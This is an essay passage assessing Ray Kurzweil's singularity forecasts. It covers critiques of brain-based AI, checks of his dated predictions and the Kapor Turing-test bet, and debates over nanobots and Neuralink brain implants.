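That reply is fair because the brake is only a tendency, and Allen and Greaves didn't measure it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* finds too little support for their main claims. It also distinguishes three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. The brake applies most directly to the first.

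Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanners let people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together. A perfect copy of a brain might make theory unnecessary, but someone still has to know which details the scanner must record.

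They thought attempts to build intelligence from scratch had produced only narrow and brittle programs. They wrote that the best medical programs contained immensely detailed knowledge of the human body but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He again defended his law by comparing it to the laws that describe a gas, and repeated that when one computing technology reaches its limits, researchers turn to the next. This is a reasonable defence of his hardware curves, but Allen and Greaves had mainly questioned the software.

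Kurzweil wrote that he wanted researchers to work out how each type of neuron behaves and how groups of neurons connect, and then use what they learned to design AI, rather than simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He also called it "simply impossible" for every circuit to be unique, because human genes could not hold that many separate designs. He thought the cortex repeats one kind of pattern recognizer about a billion times, but by 2013 he had lowered that figure to 300 million.

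Kurzweil and Allen both believed that human-level software depended on neuroscience, but they disagreed about how long it would take. Kurzweil had expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, and in an interview that Econlib (2005) quotes, he predicted effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. By 2011 he was a little less committed to this approach, and remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

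### What the genome limits

Kurzweil bases his claim about genes on a calculation that he had used for years. The human genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair takes two bits to record because there are four possible letters, so the total is six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which he rounds up to 800 million. Because many sequences repeat, one of them hundreds of thousands of times, he says that lossless compression reduces the total to about 50 million bytes. According to a press report that Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Kurzweil assigned half of the compressed total to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which he equated to about a million lines of code.

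The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would fill about 460 trillion bytes, some 18 million times the brain's supposed share of the genome. The genes can't contain such a list, so they must contain rules for growing the connections. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil describes these as processes that start from randomness and then organize themselves.

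Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome is less certain than he suggests. He gave 23 million bytes in the Edge piece and a range of 30 to 100 million in 2006. The larger problem is that he calls the compression lossless. The genome's repeated sequences have mutated over millions of years and no longer match exactly, so a lossless program has to store the differences. Good lossless programs reduce the human genome only to about 600 million bytes.

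However, Kurzweil could reach a similar number another way. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8 percent of the human genome, or some 60 million bytes. Even 600 million bytes would be far too few to list the brain's connections, so his argument doesn't depend on the exact size.

The biologist P. Z. Myers, who had also attacked Kurzweil's milestone chart, raised a different objection in August 2010. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not the design of the brain. As an embryo grows, its cells divide, move and signal to one another, and what each cell does depends on its neighbours and its history. Myers's example was RHEB, a small protein that helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists could not deduce its role from its sequence and had to discover through experiments how it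 interacts with other proteins.

Myers added that Kurzweil's method would compress RHEB to about 12 bytes. This figure is unfair because the savings come mostly from repetitive stretches of DNA, and the part of the gene that codes for RHEB would still need well over a hundred bytes. But Myers's main point doesn't depend on the number.

Kurzweil replied that he had never suggested deriving a brain from a genome and had only wanted to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that nobody can conclude that Microsoft Word is simple by counting the transistors in an Intel chip.

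The comparison is only partly right. Word is complicated because programmers put information into it from outside the chip, so Myers needs a similar outside source for the design of the brain. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) suggests sensory input. The visual cortex develops properly only if the eyes receive light, and the language areas only if the child hears speech, so the brain is never finished before its environment affects it. Kurzweil could accept this, since he agrees that learning adds a great deal of information and says the same is true of AI. Engineers can also give a machine pictures and speech.

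The genome figure limits how much evolution can have stored in DNA about the brain's design, so it counts against Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution refined every circuit individually, at least if each circuit was supposed to have its own genetic instructions. But it doesn't limit the complexity of the adult brain. It is also little help in estimating how long scientists will need to understand one, because a small amount of information can still be hard to work out, just as a ten-character password can be hard to guess even when its length is known.

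The figure of a million lines of code is also misleading, because the code needs a living cell to carry it out. A programmer who wanted to grow a brain in a computer would have to simulate the chemistry as well, and even a short program for that might take impossibly long to run.

Myers called predicting a protein's shape from its sequence an unsolved "essential first step". Ten years later AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Myers also predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown sequence and describe everything the protein does. He was right, because knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know everything it does. But AlphaFold weakens the argument that understanding must come first, because it learned from well over 100,000 known structures without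 anyone writing down a full theory of folding.

### Does research keep getting harder?

Economists have since measured something close to the complexity brake. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the pace of progress in several fields with the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

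Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites this result as one reason to doubt that self-improving machines will produce an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people soon catch the fish near the surface and must then go deeper for shrewder ones. Drug companies, for example, won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but for fewer than one in the 2000s.

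Companies kept hiring more researchers as research got harder, so Kurzweil's price curves held up, and the chip figures don't refute them. But the number of researchers rose eighteenfold in 43 years, doubling roughly every ten years. No industry can keep that up for long with human researchers, and Thorstad calls it unsustainable.

Thorstad mainly argues against a growth rate that Kurzweil doesn't predict. In one model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within eighteen months and then becomes infinite. Thorstad replies that fast growth often slows down. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past figures well but gave an infinite number of people by 2026, when the actual number is a little over eight billion. He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its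 supporters have offered, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

Walsh shows how a machine could improve itself forever and never become more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Its first redesign might add 50 percent of its original intelligence, the next 25 percent, the next 12.5 percent, and so on. Naam reaches the same limit in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* by assuming that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself, but that successor could improve on itself by only 19 percent, and so on. All these gains together would never more than double the first AI's intelligence.

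Naam's ceiling appears only if every generation gets the same amount of time to design the next. Under his assumption about difficulty, if a machine needed four years to design one twice as intelligent, its successor would need eight years to do the same, and the one after that would need sixteen. Intelligence would keep rising without limit, but much too slowly for an explosion.

In the chip industry, the research needed for each doubling grew much more slowly than that. Transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If every doubling of computing power also doubled the number of AI researchers at work, the next doubling would take a little over half as long, so progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

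Doubling computing power may not double the amount of useful research, and researchers would still have to wait for experiments and chip factories. Thorstad also questions the claim that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, which assumes that it doubles every two years as transistor counts do. The figures from Bloom and colleagues are good evidence that a fixed number of researchers will make ever slower progress, but they can't show whether machines will be able to supply the extra researchers.

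Walsh doubted that they would. He argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. When he wrote in 2016, deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from data, had greatly improved speech recognition, but it had not improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human engineers. The recent argument over whether the singularity has begun is partly about how far that has changed. Walsh disputed runaway growth, but he still expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, between about 2046 and 2056, which is close to Kurzweil's date of 2045.

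Speech recognition also shows the risk of declaring a field stuck too early. In 2010, *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* used it as an example of diminishing returns, with each small gain in accuracy far harder to achieve than the last. Within a few years, deep learning had overtaken the older methods.

### Brain maps and language models

Neuroscientists have made progress in mapping brains since 2011. In October 2024 an international group called FlyWire published a wiring map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 a project that included Allen's institute published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of many of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. A preprint from October 2025 covers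 the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which together have about 166,000 neurons.

A whole mouse brain is some 500 times larger than the mapped piece, and a human brain is more than a million times larger. Myers had complained that Kurzweil gave no starting value for his exponential growth in brain science and no way to measure it, and these maps show why that matters. In 1986 biologists published the first complete wiring map of an animal's nervous system, that of a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. If the number of mapped neurons keeps growing at the average rate from that worm to the 2024 fly, it will reach the number in a human brain in about 2107. The same calculation for connections, from the worm to the mouse sample, gives about 2067. Neither date is very reliable, but the forty-year gap between them comes only from the choice of what to count.

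A map is also only a start, as Allen and Greaves said of the bird. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't reproduce all its behaviour in a simulation. Results from the fly are somewhat more encouraging for Cannon's side. One team turned the fly's wiring map into a simulation with very simplified neurons, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. So wiring alone can explain some circuits. But nobody has the effective model of the whole human brain that Kurzweil expected by now, and Allen and Greaves have been much closer to the truth about the pace of brain science.

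Allen and Greaves were wrong about what AI would need. Engineers built large language models without a detailed theory of cognition or a map of anyone's brain, though the models' artificial neurons descend from a simple 1940s idea of how brain cells work. The models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The same model can translate, write programs, answer medical questions and handle the tightrope walker example. Engineers' limited understanding of how the finished models work resembles another complexity brake, but they have kept building better ones.

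Matching people at everything may still require a theory of the mind, as a defender of Allen could argue. But he and Greaves had cited the narrowness of existing programs as evidence that AI would not get far without one, and that evidence no longer holds. Kurzweil deserves little credit for how this happened, because he too had expected the software to come from brain science. He was lucky that his forecast for machines didn't depend on that expectation.

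Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with machines looks weaker than his forecast for AI. A company can train a language model without knowing how the cortex stores a thought, but engineers who want to connect a cortex to the cloud, or copy a person from a scan, will need to know a great deal about it. Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake to argue that human-level AI would arrive later than Kurzweil predicted, but it is now a much stronger reason to expect a delay in the merger.

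## Kurzweil's dated predictions, checked

Kurzweil's two main dates, 2029 and 2045, are still in the future, but he has published many smaller predictions whose dates have passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil says 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 came true. Independent graders put the figure at less than half for 2009 and about a quarter for 2019.

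### Two scores for 2009

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His 86 percent accuracy figure combines the first two groups. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next year or two, which he thought fair because he had made his predictions by decade. Counting only the 115 he marked correct gives 78 percent.

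Kurzweil had earlier scored himself even higher, at 94 percent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he found 108 predictions in the same book and called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Other people repeated the 86 percent figure as if it covered his whole career. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, describing the 147 predictions as made "since the 1990's", although they all come from one book and concern one year.

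Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the predictions into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them graded statements. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked them true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer graded all 172, and the nine made 531 judgements in total.

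In instructions printed in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told graders to be generous about dates and give credit for anything that was true by 2011. They took no marks off for obvious predictions, but they were not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have used it, so a statement that made sense only in hindsight didn't count.

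The volunteers judged 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, judged 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Members of the second group could choose which predictions to grade and could see one another's marks, so the first result deserves more weight.

### How one prediction gets two marks

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct. To get close to a dozen, he counted the phone, camera and music player in someone's pockets, the printer on the desk, and each processing core inside a single chip. One of Armstrong's readers objected that a chip with several cores is still one computer.

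He also predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, and again marked himself essentially correct. But the aircraft he named as already in service, the Raven-B, is a hand-launched reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of four and a half feet. The bird-sized machines he cited were still in development. Nearly ten years later, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) found that the public still hadn't heard of tiny flying weapons.

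Kurzweil also predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. In 2010 he acknowledged that they didn't, but he marked the prediction partly correct because dictation apps had become popular on phones. Given the same facts, the obvious mark under Armstrong's instructions is "false".

Alex Knapp graded the 2009 predictions for Forbes and found most of them wrong. The New Atlantis picked out one of these, that cheaper computing would bring continued economic expansion and falling prices outside the computer industry. The American economy was about a fifth larger in 2009 than in 1999, but it had just been through its worst recession since the 1930s. Consumer prices rose nearly 30 percent over the decade but fell slightly in 2009, mainly because oil had become cheaper. A generous grader could call both parts of the prediction true, although computers had little to do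 with the fall in prices.

The score also depends on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers graded these as two predictions, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though nobody had built the intelligent roads.

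None of these percentages shows how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems about right. A reader suggested a better test, in which ordinary people say beforehand which of Kurzweil's predictions they believe, and everyone compares the results ten years later. Another reader had done this in the margins of the 1999 book in high school, but had probably left the copy at home when they went to college.

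### Twenty years ahead

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) instructed them to judge by the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* gives the result as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

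| Graders | Year predicted | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The graders were unanimous on only five of the 105 statements, all about virtual reality, and they marked all five false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images that could fool people into thinking the caller was in the room, and artificial touch that covered the whole body and felt fully convincing. His highest-rated prediction was that there would still be a human underclass. The next highest was that privacy would still be a political issue, with databases recording nearly everything people did.

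Kurzweil's defenders can say that he is right about what will happen and merely early, but his errors are not regular enough to correct for. If he is always ten years early, human-level AI will arrive in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from the books in which he first gave the dates, they become 2059 and 2085. Neither adjustment fits his prediction in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

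### Which kinds of prediction failed

Armstrong's totals don't separate computers from medicine, so any comparison by subject has to rely on individual predictions. One of his readers thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software.

Kurzweil was right about the general direction of computing hardware. By 2009, laptops were outselling desktops, and most could connect to the internet wirelessly. He also predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009, but IBM's Sequoia did not reach that speed until 2012. The fastest machine of 2010 was nearly eight times slower. Three years is a small error on a trend that lasts for decades, though a large one for anyone relying on the date. He was less accurate about how engineers would build computers. The carbon-nanotube circuits he predicted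 had not arrived by 2019, and data centres still kept most of their data on spinning disks, which he had expected to disappear.

Much of the software he predicted arrived late. He expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, but the first apps were only just appearing then, and they became good enough for ordinary conversation some years later. He also predicted wide use of "massively parallel neural nets" in 2019, although most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks when he wrote. That prediction was impressive, but he expected genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, to be just as widespread.

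He was less reliable about what people would choose to do. As *So how did these predictions for 2020 work out* (2020) notes, he expected people to rarely use paper books and documents by 2019, but Americans bought nearly 700 million printed books that year. He also expected most meetings and most teaching to happen remotely. The equipment existed by 2019, but people preferred to meet in person and did so until the pandemic. Having the technology was not enough to change people's habits, as was also true of electric motors in factories.

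Kurzweil's most striking failure was in medicine, where he predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 years by 2019. In the United States, it rose from about 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.9 in 2019, a gain of about two years rather than the more than 23 he expected. He was right that people would wear devices that monitor their health, but he had also counted on treatments that would transform the body.

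Kurzweil also marked his medical predictions for 2009 leniently. For example, he had predicted that bioengineered treatments would have reduced deaths from cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. He marked this correct because deaths from heart disease had fallen from 259.9 to 211.0 per 100,000 Americans between 1999 and 2006. But he attributed much of the improvement to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he counted as bioengineering. He added that the effects of new gene-based cancer drugs would appear only in later statistics.

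In the same report he made a new forecast that medical methods would be a million times more powerful for the same cost within 20 years, or by about 2030, reasoning that medicine had become an information technology. That requires a doubling every year. The cost of reading a human genome, probably the field's best case, fell from about $30,000 in late 2010 to about $500 in 2022, roughly a sixtyfold improvement. Annual doubling would have made it about four thousand times cheaper.

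Kurzweil's predictions do seem to be weakest where they matter most for the merger. A merger needs cheap computing, capable software and a way to connect them to the body, and his predictions have been most accurate on the first two. Virtual reality that people can feel requires much less contact with the nervous system than a link to the neocortex would, yet he expected even that far too early. This evidence is weaker than five unanimous failures would suggest, however, because the five statements are close to being a single prediction.

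### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet was the first entry on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for wagers about the distant future. Kurzweil says they put up $20,000, which will go with interest to a foundation the winner chooses.

The two men negotiated rules much harder to satisfy than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each hold two-hour typed conversations with a computer and with each of three people trying to show that they are human, so the test takes 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

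The rules also exclude judges and human contestants whose intelligence has been raised by neural implants, outside computers or genetic engineering. Kurzweil expects such people to become common in the decade after the bet ends, so he agreed to a contest between machines and people who have not merged with them.

Kapor argued that a machine would lack the experience it needed. People have bodies and emotions, and they learn most of what they know by living in the world. Much of this knowledge is tacit and never written down, so a computer couldn't get it from books. He thought a machine might win the quiz show Jeopardy!, which mainly tests recall of facts, but he doubted that one would show real imagination. He expected that a judge with two hours to ask about anything would find the gaps.

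Kurzweil argued that computers would have more than enough power by 2029, and that brain scans would give engineers the methods they needed to build a machine that could then read through human literature. He agreed that a body matters to human intelligence, but thought machines could have bodies too, real or virtual.

Language models have since weakened both arguments. They can discuss pain, smells and embarrassment fairly convincingly after learning mostly from text, so people had written down more of their experience than Kapor thought. But the methods used to build them didn't come from brain scans. If Kurzweil wins, it will be largely because a machine could learn so much by reading, which is the part of his argument that Kapor attacked most directly.

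In the best-known recent test, reported in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, each judge spent five minutes typing to a person and a machine at the same time and then had to say which was which. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 detailed instructions to play a particular kind of young person, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36 percent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, which suggests that some judges didn't ask very searching questions.

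Alan Turing would probably have accepted this result as a success, since he predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30 percent of the time after five minutes. But the result doesn't settle Kapor and Kurzweil's bet. Under their rules, a judge has two hours, talks to one contestant at a time, and can return to an earlier answer an hour later to check for inconsistencies. The experiment can't show whether a model would pass under those conditions.

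The bet runs until the end of 2029, so Kapor can't win it yet, while Kurzweil would win as soon as a machine passed the full test. Kurzweil has already prepared for a narrow defeat in a film he made about the singularity, in which an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but says his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. Four years would be a small error in a forecast made thirty years ahead, but when he called his 2009 predictions "essentially correct", he allowed himself an error of only a year or two.

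### Dates that suit the forecaster

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to transfer their minds to computers. She found that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, who had called the singularity a mirage, named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, according to which people predict that the technology they long for will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it.

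Kurzweil fits this pattern fairly well, though two dates from one man can't establish a law. He was 51 when he published the 2029 date, and an American man of that age could expect to live to about 78. He will turn 81 in 2029. The 2045 date fits only if he lives far longer than average, which he intends to do.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the claim on a larger scale. Their database held 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. If the law held, those dates would cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths. They found no evidence that the dates do.

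This clears AI forecasters in general, but not necessarily the people Maes had in mind. She looked at predictions of mind transfer, which offers the forecaster a way to escape death. Human-level AI offers that only to someone who, like Kurzweil, thinks it will soon lead to much longer lives, and few people in the larger database may have thought so.

Armstrong and Sotala did, however, find that forecasters most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were writing decades ago or recently. A date that stays twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to be exciting and too far off to check soon. Kurzweil deserves some credit for not moving his date, which was thirty years away when he first published it and is now about three.

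They also found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. They had expected this, because people develop good judgement when they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out. Grace (2016) later reported an error in the paper, so the finding about experts warrants some caution.

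Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has not ended, but his thirty-year deadline passed in 2023. By then language models could write essays and computer programs, but nobody had built the strongly superhuman mind he meant. Vinge died in March 2024, aged 79, months after the deadline, which fits the pattern Maes described.

### The 2029 date beside other forecasts

When Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date, most experts thought it absurdly early. Many have since moved closer to his view. Grace has led several surveys of AI researchers, including one in late 2023 that drew 2,778 replies. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060.

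In the same survey, the predicted date was 69 years later, in 2116, when researchers were asked about machines that could do every occupation instead of every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two abilities should arrive at about the same time. The gap suggests that the researchers' answers did not come from a settled view of the future.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have been much closer to Kurzweil. In December 2024 they gave a 25 percent chance of general AI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2031. Their definition includes a two-hour Turing test, as the Kapor bet does, but it also requires the same system to answer expert-level questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

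Kurzweil relies on the Turing test because he thinks a good enough judge can use conversation to probe any ability. In a typed conversation, a judge can ask how to fit a wheel but can't find out whether the machine can fit one. The researchers were asked about every task, including physical ones, so part of the gap between his 2029 and their 2047 exists because they were predicting different milestones, and only the rest is disagreement about timing.

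## Linking the brain to computers, from nanobots to implants

A machine that passes the Turing test in 2029 would still be separate from the people who built it, and Kurzweil expects nanobots to connect the two. In a passage of his 2024 book that the Vietnamese news site Znews published in translation, he writes that the nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, without surgery. They would link only the top layers of the neocortex to simulated neurons in the cloud, and people could then add more simulated layers.

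Kurzweil thinks this link needs far fewer connections than the brain has neurons. He estimates that the whole brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ operations per second, but most of them do low-level work and some, such as those that control digestion, have nothing to do with thought. His rough judgement is therefore that the link needs millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections. Ten million would be about one for every 1,600 of the cortex's 16 billion neurons.

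The capillaries are a sensible route in some ways. Most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimetre of one, and ten million devices the size of red blood cells would take up only about a cubic millimetre. But each device would have to stop in the right place without blocking the vessel, then either sense a neuron through the vessel wall or get past the blood-brain barrier, a tight layer of cells that keeps most particles out of the brain.

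Kurzweil has also been inconsistent about the size of the devices. In 2013 he compared them to blood cells, but PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him on "robots the size of molecules". A blood cell is thousands of times wider than a small molecule, and machines of such different sizes face different physical problems.

### Richard Jones on machines in warm water

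The British physicist Richard Jones (2008) wrote about those problems in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, for the same IEEE Spectrum report that carried Nordmann's essay. He traced the idea of nanobots largely to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* described tiny machines made from the stiffest materials available, with gears, electric motors and even mechanical computers. Jones thought no nanotechnology work then under way would bring about what believers in the singularity expected, at least "not in the next century".

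The inside of the body is a very bad place for gears, according to the excerpts from his article in Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*. At the scale of a cell, water behaves like thick molasses. Its molecules constantly strike every component, making it bend and stretch at random, a jiggling that physicists call Brownian motion. Surfaces that come close together tend to stick, and proteins are the stickiest of all, so they could coat a nanobot and clog its moving parts.

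Brownian motion affects small objects much more than large ones. By the standard formula for a sphere in water at body temperature, a particle 100 nanometres wide drifts about sixty times its own width in one second, while one the size of a blood cell drifts only about a tenth of its width. A nanobot as large as a blood cell could therefore hold its course fairly well, but it would need much smaller parts inside, and water or heat would shake those.

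Drexler's followers point out that cells are already full of molecular machines. Jones agrees that this proves complex machines can work at that scale, but says the cell's machines have soft parts and work on different principles from Drexler's. Random motion carries molecules to where the cell uses them, stickiness holds matching molecules together, and a protein does its job by changing shape when another molecule binds to it. Cells' motors depend on this random motion, while rigid gears have to withstand it. Jones expected medical nanobots to be "more bio than bot" because they would imitate cells.

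Jones didn't claim that Drexler's machines were impossible, although the magazine's contents page said they "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute, which promotes research into advanced nanotechnology, pointed out that Jones had said in an earlier book that he didn't think they contradicted any physical law.

### The defenders of nanobots

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who were designing diamond machines, wrote a letter to the magazine, but it published someone else's letter instead. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, called the problems "research challenges, not showstoppers". They argued that engineers can coat a surface so that proteins don't stick to it, and that sealed housings would protect the gears.

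Jones answered them in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He wrote that such coatings work well in the laboratory but much less well in the body, which soon clears away drug particles that carry them. He also saw no convincing design for the housings. A computer chip can stay sealed because only electrical signals pass in and out, but a medical nanobot would have to exchange molecules with its surroundings and keep everything else out.

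This is a good answer for robots that repair cells. It matters less for a brain link, which mainly has to exchange signals, and today's brain implants keep their electronics in sealed cases. But a nanobot too small to hold a useful battery would still need power, either from chemicals in the blood or from outside the head.

Freitas and Merkle also said that diamond motors, unlike biological ones, don't need random motion to work. Jones agreed, but thought the motion would probably harm the motors, and nobody can remove it from a warm body. Freitas and Merkle cited experiments in which rigid surfaces slid over each other with almost no friction. Jones replied that even diamond parts would be "rather floppy" if they were only a few atoms thick, and asked for simulations.

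Other defenders, in the comments beneath Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*, suggested making nanobots in a factory and putting only the finished machines into the body. Jones knew this, but objected that the finished machines would still have to get power, sense their surroundings and compute mechanically in warm water. A defender in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that microscopes already position single atoms precisely at room temperature. This shows that heat alone need not ruin precise work, but a microscope's tip is attached to a large, steady instrument, and a nanobot in the bloodstream would have nothing comparable to hold it still.

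Freitas and Merkle complained, reasonably, that the few people working on diamond nanomachines had shared an estimated $150,000 a year at most over fifteen years, while the American government's nanotechnology programme had been spending about $1 billion a year since 2001. The lack of results therefore doesn't prove much about whether the machines are possible. But it counts against Kurzweil's timetable, because an effort that had scarcely begun in 2008 would have to produce safe devices for the human brain by the 2030s. Nobody has yet built such a robot, even outside the body. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a later assessment, warns that the engineering obstacles may be insurmountable.

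The soft approach has done better. Jones predicted increasingly sophisticated devices for delivering drugs, and during the pandemic billions of people received mRNA vaccines inside fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide. These particles carry the mRNA into cells, but they don't steer, compute or send messages.

Jones also checked some of Kurzweil's evidence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would provide fully convincing virtual reality by 2030, based partly on the claim that researchers could already exchange signals with neurons without touching them. In Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, Jones describes the two papers behind this claim. In one, researchers had grown neurons in a flat layer on a chip, and the neurons had to touch the transistors. In the other, researchers attached tiny semiconductor crystals to neurons and only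 suggested that future devices might communicate through them. Jones thought that the science was exciting but that it couldn't support Kurzweil's dates.

### What Neuralink has achieved

Meanwhile, surgeons have implanted working brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or write signals to it, in a small number of people. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance's LIFE magazine cover story, *The Merge*, describes how Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a swimming accident, became Neuralink's first patient on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

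The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, which pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons. Software learns which signals go with which intended movements and uses them to move a cursor. The implant sends commands out to a computer, and Arbaugh sees the results on a screen like anyone else, so Vance's claim that he would have AI "fused right into his brain" is misleading.

Neuralink measures performance in bits per second. The user clicks on squares in a grid as they light up, and each correct click earns more bits on a grid with more squares. On a grid of 1,025 squares, a correct click earns ten bits, so someone who makes one correct click per second and no mistakes scores 10. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people with a mouse usually score 8 to 10.

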